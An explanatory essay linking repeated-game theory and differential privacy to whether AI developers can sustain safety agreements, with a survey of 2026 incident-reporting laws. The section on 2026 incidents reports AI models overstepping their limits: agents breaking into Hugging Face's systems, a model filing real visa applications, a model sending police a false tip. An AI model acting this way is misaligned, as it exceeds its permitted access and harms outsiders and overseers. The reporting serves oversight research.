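# Differentially private safety reporting and the sustainability of cooperation among AI developers

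## What do the folk theorem, imperfect monitoring and differential privacy say?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, each hold safety information that matters to the others, such as how often their models misbehaved or scored highly on tests for dangerous abilities. Each has reasons not to share this information with rivals under its own name. One way around this is pooling, in which a third party collects every company's reports and publishes only a total, perhaps with random noise added so that nobody can infer what any one company reported.

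Suppose the same developers have also agreed to do something burdensome, such as finishing their safety tests before each release, and no court enforces the agreement. Can they still hold each other to it if they see only anonymous or noised statistics about each other?

Game theorists study how players who meet repeatedly can keep agreements that no outsider enforces. Differential privacy is computer scientists' standard measure of how much a published statistic reveals about any one contributor. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018) combined the two in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. They proved that when players' signals about each other are private enough, repeating a game supports almost nothing beyond what playing it once would. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) give tighter conditions for large groups in *Repeated Games with Many Players*.

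### A game for ten developers

Take n developers. In every reporting period each of them chooses to be careful, which means doing the agreed safety work, or to rush. A developer's payoff for the period is:

0.2 + 0.6 × (share of developers who are careful) − 0.2 if it is careful itself

All developers benefit when a larger share of them are careful, because one company's accident can bring public distrust and regulation down on the whole industry. But each company bears the cost of its own care alone. The payoff is a benefit that rises with the share who cooperate, minus a fixed cost of cooperating, as in the opening example in Sugaya and Wolitzky. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for real companies. The calculations for this game do not come from published work, and whether real developers face such a game is a separate question.

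With ten developers the payoffs look like this:

| Other developers who are careful | Payoff from being careful | Payoff from rushing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The payoff from rushing is 0.14 higher than the payoff from care in every row. A developer that switches from rushing to care gains 0.06 because the share of careful developers rises by one tenth, but it loses 0.2 by taking care. Rushing is therefore the better choice whatever the others do.

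The stage game is the game played once per period, and a static equilibrium is a set of choices in it from which no player gains by switching alone. The only static equilibrium here is for all ten to rush. Each then earns 0.2, whereas each would earn 0.6 if all ten took care. Universal care is not an equilibrium because a lone defector gains 0.14. That is a fairly small amount, and much of the theory concerns whether something can offset that gain.

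Whether a developer gains by taking care also depends on the number of developers, n. Care returns 0.6/n to the developer that takes it, so a developer does better by taking care when n is two, does equally well either way when n is three, and does better by rushing when n is four or more.

### How repetition deters a breach

The ten developers now play the stage game in every period, with no known last period. Each values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff today, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and is near 1 for a patient developer. The discount factor can also account for the chance that the game stops, since a payoff that may never arrive is worth less today.

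Suppose every developer follows a simple rule: be careful as long as everybody has been careful so far, and rush for ever after the first breach. A developer that rushes gains 0.14 at once. From the next period on it earns 0.2 where it would have earned 0.6, a loss of 0.4 per period, and the present value of that stream of losses is 0.4 × δ/(1 − δ). The threat deters the breach if

0.4 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.14,

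which holds for any δ of about 0.26 or more. A developer need give the next period only about a quarter of the weight of the present one. The threat is also believable. Once the others are rushing, rushing is each developer's best reply, so nobody has to act against its own interest to carry the punishment out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit the economist James Friedman with the general version of this argument: patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to a static equilibrium, by threatening to return to that equilibrium.

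The folk theorem goes further and establishes that players who discount the future little enough can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives every player more than their minmax payoff. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. With two players, no further condition is needed, but for three or more, Fudenberg and Maskin add a technical condition that lets the group reward those who carry out a punishment, so that they remain willing to punish.

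In the ten-developer game, the others can punish a developer most severely by rushing, and it can then secure a payoff of 0.2 by rushing too. This is also its payoff in the static equilibrium, so no punishment is harsher than a general return to rushing. When δ is below 0.26, therefore, no scheme of threats can make permanent universal care an equilibrium.

The folk theorem cannot be used to predict behaviour, because the repeated game has many equilibria. Universal rushing is an equilibrium at every δ. If developers are patient enough, so is an arrangement in which nine are always careful and the tenth always rushes. The nine then earn 0.54 each and the tenth earns 0.74, all above the floor of 0.2. In the lecture notes *Using Differential Privacy to Analyze the Equilibria of Repeated Games*, Roth (2014) calls this abundance good news for somebody who wants to bring about a good equilibrium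 but bad news for somebody who wants to forecast behaviour.

The argument also depends on the game having no known last round. Fudenberg and Maskin recall the classic counterexample, a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed and known number of times. Both players defect in the last round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Foreseeing this, they also defect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

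### Signals that everybody sees

So far every developer has seen exactly what every other developer did, a condition called perfect monitoring. Under imperfect monitoring, developers see only a signal, and their actions affect only the probability of each signal. The signal can mislead because a careful developer suffers a lapse, which is a bad outcome that happens by chance, or because the body that publishes the figures adds noise on purpose.

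Under perfect monitoring, a threat of punishment harms nobody, because in equilibrium nobody ever has to carry it out. When monitoring is noisy, some bad signals will arrive even in periods when everybody kept the agreement, and the group must either punish innocent players or lose its deterrent by ignoring the signals. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) treats this as a statistical testing problem in which the players manage the rates of false alarms and missed breaches. It proves that sufficiently patient players can still support any feasible payoffs above the floor, though only as an approximate equilibrium.

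Monitoring is public when all players see the same signal, as they would with a published industry total. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved the classic result that the folk theorem still holds with noisy public signals if those signals allow statistical identification. This means that there are combinations of actions at which, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by the other. Over time, players can then infer statistically whose conduct is out of line and shift future rewards from that player to the rest.

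Suppose the public signal is an anonymous count of careful developers, and all ten are meant to be careful. The count falls by one whether developer A or developer B rushes, so nobody can tell the two breaches apart. But if A is meant to be careful in some period while B is meant to rush, a breach by A lowers the count and a breach by B raises it, so the two can be told apart. The theorem requires only that suitable combinations of actions exist, so anonymity by itself does not prevent the theorem from applying.

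According to *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2010), a digest of the 1994 paper on an economist's blog, typical games have such combinations if there are at least as many possible signals as any two players have actions in total. For two developers with two actions each, the threshold is four signals. The count from zero to ten has eleven possible values and meets it, but an on/off alarm has only two. The digest also quotes the original paper's explanation that some well-known punishment schemes waste so much because they treat all players alike, and that even a slight asymmetry between players is enough to restore the theorem.

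A developer might learn about the others from its own results as well as from the published signal. If its profits revealed the careful share exactly, adding noise to the published total would hide nothing. Pai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a player's payoff in each period depends only on its own action and the signal it sees, and matches the stage-game payoff on average. The ten-developer game can meet this assumption because its payoff is linear in the careful share, so a noisy but unbiased share gives the correct payoff on average. The assumption is much stronger for a real company, which has its own sales figures and its own view of the market.

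### Signals that each player sees alone

Monitoring is private when each player receives a signal that the others do not see. A developer might hear from a shared supplier that a rival skipped a test, or form its own estimate from the rival's product. The signals may be correlated, and public monitoring is the special case in which they are identical.

Private signals make punishment harder to coordinate. A developer that receives bad news does not know whether the others received it too. If it starts rushing as punishment, the others may mistake this for a new breach, but if it holds back, a real breach may go unpunished. Because of this problem, it was unclear for years how far the folk theorem extended.

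The working paper *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2011) shows that the theorem generically holds for any number of players, without communication, when each player has sufficiently many possible signals. The payoff floor is set by punishments that use no randomisation. The journal version, under the same title (Sugaya 2022), covers the two-player game. The problem is easier when players can exchange costless public messages. For that case, *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) proves the version of the theorem that relies on a return to static equilibrium. It assumes individual full rank, a weaker-looking condition which requires, roughly, that each player's different actions produce statistically different signals.

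In all these theorems, the number of players and the quality of the signal are fixed before δ is chosen close enough to 1, so enough patience can make up for any amount of noise in the signal. Sugaya and Wolitzky object that this leaves out large groups whose members are patient, but not patient relative to the size of the group. It also leaves out what an actual group of developers would want to know, which is what they can sustain with the δ and the signal they have. Answering that requires a measure of how much a signal depends on any single player, and differential privacy supplies one.

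### Differential privacy

Exact totals and averages can reveal one person's data even though they name nobody. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2025), in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, illustrate this with an invented firm that has 25 employees and announces an average salary of $500,000. It hires a 26th and updates the figure to $505,000. Anyone can now work out that the new employee earns $630,000. Likewise, given an exact total of incidents at ten developers, nine of them can pool their own figures and subtract them to find the tenth's. Fioretto and colleagues conclude that no perfectly accurate and deterministic method can protect privacy through repeated releases, and that randomness is essential.

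Differential privacy is a definition of what the randomness must achieve. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe it as a promise to each contributor that taking part will make almost no difference to what anybody publishes, whatever other information is in circulation. Pai and colleagues carry the definition over to games by putting the players' actions in the place of the contributors' data. Let P(E) be the probability that the signal falls in some set E, given everybody's actions, and let P′(E) be the same probability after one player has changed action. The signal is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, for every player, every such change and every set E,

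P(E) ≤ e^ε × P′(E) + γ.

The parameter ε caps the proportional change in the probability of any result. At ε = 0.5, no result can become more than e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable because one developer rushed. The parameter γ allows a further additive change. A publisher that releases the full list of names 1 time in 100 and a blank page otherwise has ε = 0 and γ = 0.01. The risk of such a leak is one reason designers usually keep γ very small. Smaller values of either parameter mean more privacy and, other things equal, a less accurate statistic.

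Pai and colleagues use the definition of differential privacy only to measure how little a signal responds to one player. The measure applies whether the noise was added deliberately or was already there.

The definition is now a working standard outside game theory. Fioretto and colleagues list Apple, Google, Meta and LinkedIn among its users, along with the US government, which applied it to the results of the 2020 Census. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is official US guidance on assessing claims of differential privacy.

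### A noised count

The best-known way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism. The publisher computes the true statistic and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise equals the statistic's sensitivity divided by ε, where sensitivity is the most that one participant can change the true value. This noise satisfies the definition with γ = 0.

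In the ten-developer game one developer can change the number of careful developers by at most one, so the sensitivity is 1. At ε = 0.5 the scale of the noise is 2, and its standard deviation is about 2.8. Consider the chance that the published figure comes out at 9 or lower:

| What the developers did | Chance of a figure of 9 or lower | Chance of a figure of 8 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| All ten were careful | 30% | 18% |
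| Nine were careful, one rushed | 50% | 30% |

A group that treated 9 or lower as proof of a breach would raise a false alarm in 30% of the periods in which every developer had been careful, and would miss half of the real breaches. Lowering the threshold to 8 reduces both false alarms and detections. In both columns, the bad signal is 1.65 times as probable when one developer rushes as when none does. This likelihood ratio is the highest that ε = 0.5 allows, so no other threshold can improve on it.

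The same noise hides much less about the group as a whole. If all ten developers rush, the true count falls from ten to zero, and the chance that the published figure is 5 or lower rises from about 4% to about 96%. Under the general rule, called group privacy, the bound for k participants who change together is k times ε. This is what Dwork and Roth mean by learning about a population while learning nothing about an individual. An industry that publishes such a figure could recognise almost at once that standards had fallen across the group, but would have only weak evidence that a single member had rushed.

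Normally distributed noise also works, although it needs a γ above zero. In the standard form of the Gaussian mechanism, for ε below 1, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least

(sensitivity / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/γ)).

Roth prints this formula without the 2 under the root, as do Pai and colleagues. The difference does not affect how quickly the required noise shrinks as groups grow, but it does change the calculated values. For the count of careful developers with ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, the standard form, with the 2, requires a standard deviation of about 6.2, more than twice that of the Laplace noise. The Gaussian case also matters to game theory because many small independent disturbances add up to roughly normal noise, so a signal may be differentially private even though nobody designed it to be.

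### Repeated releases and later analysis

Privacy weakens as releases accumulate. Under the basic composition rule, the ε values of separate releases about the same data add up, and so do the γ values. For example, a clearing house might publish an incident count and a summary of test failures for the same quarter, each at ε = 0.5 and each depending on the same choice between care and rushing. Together, the two releases guarantee only ε = 1, so rushing by one developer can make some combination of results up to 2.7 times as probable, compared with up to 1.65 times for a result from either release alone.

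In the model of Pai and colleagues, each period's signal depends only on that period's actions, so a developer that rushes in one quarter affects only that quarter's figure. The publisher can keep issuing figures indefinitely without weakening the protection of that single choice. A developer that rushes for four quarters in a row affects four figures, and the bound for its conduct over the whole year is ε = 2, or a factor of about 7.4. Persistent breaches are therefore easier to detect than isolated ones, though the count would still not reveal who was responsible.

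Further analysis of a published figure, on the other hand, uses up no privacy. Anything computed from a differentially private result, without going back to the raw data, is at least as private as the result itself, a property called immunity to post-processing. The publisher can round the noisy count to a whole number and replace a reading of 12 with 10 without weakening the guarantee. Nine developers who read the figure also cannot extract better evidence about the tenth from it than the bound allows, whatever statistical method or computing power they use. A new signal, such as a leak or a named audit, can give them better evidence, and the noise in the count does not protect against that.

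## What do AI developers now report about safety, and who sees it?

Frontier developers already get some information about other developers by name, so a total with noise added would not be their only signal. As of December 2026, the companies disclose safety information in two main ways. Governments collect confidential reports that identify the developer, and the laws of California and New York provide for anonymized public summaries of those reports. The companies also publish test results and accounts of their own failures, partly because the law requires it and partly by choice.

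### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with safeguards too weak to contain its models, which broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers soon identified similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms.

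According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies, the firms that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. Official reporting channels played little part, although several jurisdictions already had reporting duties by then. GovAI concludes that those duties have important gaps.

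In October Anthropic disclosed a further set of cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one, Anthropic had asked a model under test to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

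A developer may therefore not learn for months what its own models did. If a group of developers relied on quarterly figures, a lapse in July could show up in the autumn count, and the group would attribute it to the wrong period.

### California's reporting law

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, is the most detailed of the American reporting laws. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are classed as "large" and have extra duties.

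Developers must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
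- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a model is liable to contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

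A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report is short and gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

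The office has set up a portal through which companies can file both kinds of report in confidence, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains. The office must restrict access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need them. The office or the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public-records law, so a rival cannot obtain them through a records request.

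Everyone else will get a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed. The first is due on January 1, 2027, and California's register of agency reports showed no early filing in August 2026. From the same date, the Attorney General must produce a similar yearly report on employees' disclosures under the law's whistleblower provisions.

The first totals may be very small. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold. This is probably because an intrusion that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage falls outside the first three categories, and the fourth concerns deception of the developer itself. California could therefore publish a count of zero for a year in which several developers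 lost control of their agents. Other developers would learn almost nothing from that count about who had been careful.

California may widen the reporting duty. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, told Pho that the Governor should have accepted his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. In September 2026 the Governor ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on expanded incident reporting and embedded auditors by November 16 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

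### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and defines a critical safety incident in much the same way, but it sets a much shorter deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may share them with other agencies, including the Attorney General (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Failure to report an incident can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. From January 2028, the office must give the Governor and Legislature a report that uses "anonymized and aggregated" incident information, the same phrase as in California's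 law.

Illinois has enacted a third law of this kind (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). According to KPMG's comparison of the three laws, the state's emergency management agency administers the Illinois law, and large developers pay a share of the cost.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Companies must also describe what they have done to fix the problem. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

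OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, which was reportable under EU law but not under California law. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered that breach but may not cover future ones. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before developers have to report it.

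European rules do even less than American state law to inform other developers. GovAI points out that the European rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons across the industry.

### A federal process and a proposed international one

Federal reporting in the United States began to develop in October 2026. President Trump had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in late September. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The visa applications prompted its first action, an instruction to developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm quickly, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

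At its first formal meeting, a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag incidents to federal officials. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and NIST, the federal standards institute, then published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents.

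According to Hoefer, the three agencies' guidance defines two kinds of event that developers can share with them. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator had put in place, even if no outsider is harmed. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The visa applications look like a control incident, although they injured nobody. The federal definition therefore covers far more of what happened in 2026 than California's does, but compliance is voluntary.

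The government's approach to companies that fail to report has already changed once. In October the task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At a meeting in November, its officials advised federal agencies to limit liability for at least 12 months so that companies would report more freely, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026, *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件*). The same article reports that five companies had signed a nonbinding accord with the President on outside audits and safeguards: Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta.

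The reporting protocols were still in development in mid-November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, so it was unclear what other developers would see. The government finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

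On October 28 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. Interested countries would first agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Wong noted that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures. The pilot, which is still only a proposal, might therefore produce evidence about developers that doesn't depend on their own reports.

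### Sharing among the companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Slides on its work for a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list three kinds of information that it handles:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions
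- threats, such as signs of an attempt to break into a developer's systems
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping somebody make a biological weapon

The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. According to the slides, information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, while an incident report usually goes from a company to an authority. The slides also include a warning against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting obligations.

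This kind of exchange helps members defend themselves, but it is weak evidence about whether they have kept an agreement. Members who receive a warning about a new jailbreak learn how models fail, but not whether the company that sent it finished its safety tests before its last release.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules, or who would see a member's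 reports.

### What companies publish under their own names

SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report under its own name whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

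Any rival can read these reports and see whether a company assessed a given risk before release. That is a much more direct sign of whether the company was careful or rushed than a count of disasters. However, the developer writes the summary itself. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith.

Companies also publish accounts of incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, meaning cases in which models act against their developers' intentions. It released six reports with the framework, and Wheatley (2026) describes both in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to Fortune. Anthropic's October report is another such account. Readers cannot rank developers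 by the number of cases they publish, because a company that searches its logs more thoroughly will find and publish more.

Outside tests avoid part of this difficulty. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models. Both companies have since given outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

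These arrangements could give other developers a signal about a named developer that someone else writes. Only two companies have announced them, and a company that agreed to such access voluntarily could presumably end it.

### Removing names, adding up and adding noise

The phrase "anonymized and aggregated" covers two operations, and differential privacy requires a third. Take an invented year in which three developers file one, one and two incident reports. (The calculations here are illustrative and come from no published source.)

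If the regulator only removes the names, the four separate descriptions it publishes may hide very little. Anyone who followed the news in 2026 would recognise OpenAI in a nameless account of agents that broke into a company hosting AI models.

If the regulator publishes an exact total, readers see the number four and no descriptions. The developer that filed two reports can subtract its own and work out that the other two companies filed two between them.

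Adding noise would prevent that inference, but the error would be large relative to small counts. One developer can change a count of careful developers by only one, but it can file any number of incident reports, so the publisher would first have to cap how many it counts from each company. With a cap of two and ε = 0.5, the Laplace noise has a scale of 4. The published figure would then miss the true total of four by more than four in about 37% of years, and in half of those years it would be negative.

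SB 53 does not call for random noise, and Wiley's account of the New York law mentions none. SB 53 also does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated", so California's Office of Emergency Services appears free to publish exact totals, totals with noise added, or summaries without company names. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, so it might withhold a figure altogether. Withholding a figure protects a company in that instance but does not guarantee differential privacy, because the decision to withhold can depend on what one company reported.

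### How many developers take part?

The state laws set criteria instead of naming companies, so the number they cover depends on how many have trained a large enough model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies should be subject to such laws among the choices California still has to make. Three companies are planning the Standards Authority, five signed the federal accord (including Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker), and the Frontier Model Forum had six members in 2024. Each of these voluntary groups includes fewer companies than the worked game, which has ten developers.

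Each member's conduct is easier to infer from a total when the group is small, but a small group may leave out developers whose conduct matters. Suppose that three of the ten developers in the game take care and the other seven rush. Each of the three earns 0.18, less than the 0.2 it would earn if everybody rushed, so no agreement among them could last, even if they saw each other's conduct perfectly. With four careful developers, each earns 0.24, and an agreement becomes worthwhile. If the three were the whole industry, each would earn 0.6.

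The important number is how many companies can damage the industry's common reputation, and it may be larger than the number any scheme covers. Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on computing power miss the risks of AI agents, and that developers who release model weights openly cannot observe the incidents that follow.

| Channel | Who receives the named version | What other developers see | Developers taking part |
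|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Nameless yearly summary from January 2027 | All above 10^26 operations |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Nameless summary from January 2028 | All above 10^26 operations |
| EU AI Act | AI Office, without undue delay | No routine sharing required | Set by legal criteria |
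| US federal process | Federal officials, immediately | Not settled | Open; five companies signed the related accord |
| Singapore's pilot (proposed) | Participating countries | Not settled | None yet |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not specified in its slides | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, for members | Six in 2024 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Not settled | Not settled | Three |
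| Transparency reports and system cards | The public, by the time of release | Named summaries, with redactions | All that SB 53 covers |
| Companies' own incident disclosures | The public, when the company chooses | Named accounts | OpenAI and Anthropic, among others |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Named reports, with redactions | Anthropic and OpenAI |

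## Why does a differentially private signal rule out cooperation?

Suppose the ten developers learn about each other only from a published total with noise added. A developer thinking of skipping its safety tests this quarter compares what it gains immediately with what it loses later if the others see a worse figure and react. The more private the total, the less one developer's choice changes the figure, and the smaller the loss the others can threaten. Pai and colleagues formalized this in the collapse result, a theorem that limits the threatened loss under every possible scheme of rewards and punishments.

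### The theorem for public signals

The theorem takes payoffs between 0 and 1, as in the ten-developer game. If the public signal in each period is (ε, γ)-differentially private, then in any equilibrium of the repeated game the players' choices in every period form an η-approximate Nash equilibrium of the stage game, with

η = δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

In an η-approximate equilibrium, no player could raise its payoff for that period by more than η by switching alone. When η = 0, this is an ordinary static equilibrium. When η is 1 or more, the theorem rules nothing out, because payoffs span a range of 1 and no switch can gain more than that.

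In the ten-developer game, rushing gains 0.14 whatever the others do. If η is below 0.14, therefore, no equilibrium can make a developer certain to be careful in any period. It may still choose at random. A developer that is careful with probability q would gain 0.14 × q by rushing for certain, so q can be at most η/0.14. When η is 0.07, for example, the theorem leaves room for each developer to be careful half the time, though it does not show that any equilibrium achieves this. (These calculations, and those below for larger versions of the game, are illustrative and come from no published source.)

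### Where privacy enters the proof

In the proof, a developer breaks the agreement once by rushing today, then from tomorrow does whatever the agreement prescribes after each published figure. The other developers also act only on the published figures. Once today's figure is out, the future therefore unfolds as it would have after the same figure without the breach. The breach can hurt the developer only by making bad figures more likely.

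Let V be the developer's average payoff per period from tomorrow on, with later periods discounted. V depends on today's figure and lies between 0 and 1. Today's payoff has a weight of 1 − δ in the developer's overall average, and V has a weight of δ. In equilibrium the breach cannot pay, so

(1 − δ) × (gain today) ≤ δ × (fall in the expected value of V).

Privacy caps the fall. Write P for the probabilities of the figures when the developer keeps the agreement and P′ for the probabilities when it rushes. The definition of differential privacy implies that, for any set E of figures,

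P′(E) ≥ e^(−ε) × P(E) − γ.

Rushing can therefore reduce the probability of a set of good figures by at most a small fraction of that probability, plus γ. This bound applies to the figures that lead to high values of V, so the expected value of V after rushing is at least e^(−ε) times its value under the agreement, minus γ. Since V is at most 1, rushing lowers its expected value by at most 1 − e^(−ε) + γ, which is at most ε + γ. Dividing both sides of the equilibrium condition by 1 − δ gives the theorem.

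With δ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0, a single breach changes the chance of punishment so little that the others can lower the developer's expected payoff by at most 0.01 per period. Over the whole discounted future, that loss is worth 0.09 today, less than the 0.14 the developer gains by rushing. A harsher punishment would not help, because the calculation already assumes the harshest one possible, a permanent drop in payoff from 1 to 0.

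The argument extends to other kinds of equilibrium. Roth gives the proof for public strategies, which depend only on published signals. If these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, the conclusion holds after every sequence of signals that can occur in that equilibrium. If they also remain an equilibrium from each point on, it holds after every sequence. Pai and colleagues also allow players to base their choices on their own past actions. A developer that rushes must then continue as if it had taken care. This gives the same η, provided that no deviation produces a signal the players had thought impossible.

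The collapse removes bad equilibria of the repeated game along with good ones. Pai and colleagues point out that in some games players can trap each other in outcomes worse than any static equilibrium, and that sufficiently private signals make those outcomes impossible too. Developers in the worked game would not benefit from this, because they already get 0.2 when everyone rushes, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to.

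### Signals that differ from player to player

When each player sees its own signal, Pai and colleagues prove the slightly weaker result that play in every period is an approximate correlated equilibrium, with the same η. The usual example of a correlated equilibrium is a traffic light. Each driver approaching a crossing sees red or green and does best to obey, because the colour indicates what drivers on the other road are about to do. The lights correlate the drivers' actions, even though each driver chooses only their own.

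Past signals can coordinate developers' actions, much as a traffic light coordinates drivers. Each developer acts on the signals it saw, and these may differ. One may have seen bad news about the group last quarter while another saw good news. If their signals tend to agree, their actions will too. A developer cannot respond to the others' exact plans, because those depend on signals it never saw. It can respond only to what its own signals imply about the others' signals, which is the condition that defines a correlated equilibrium.

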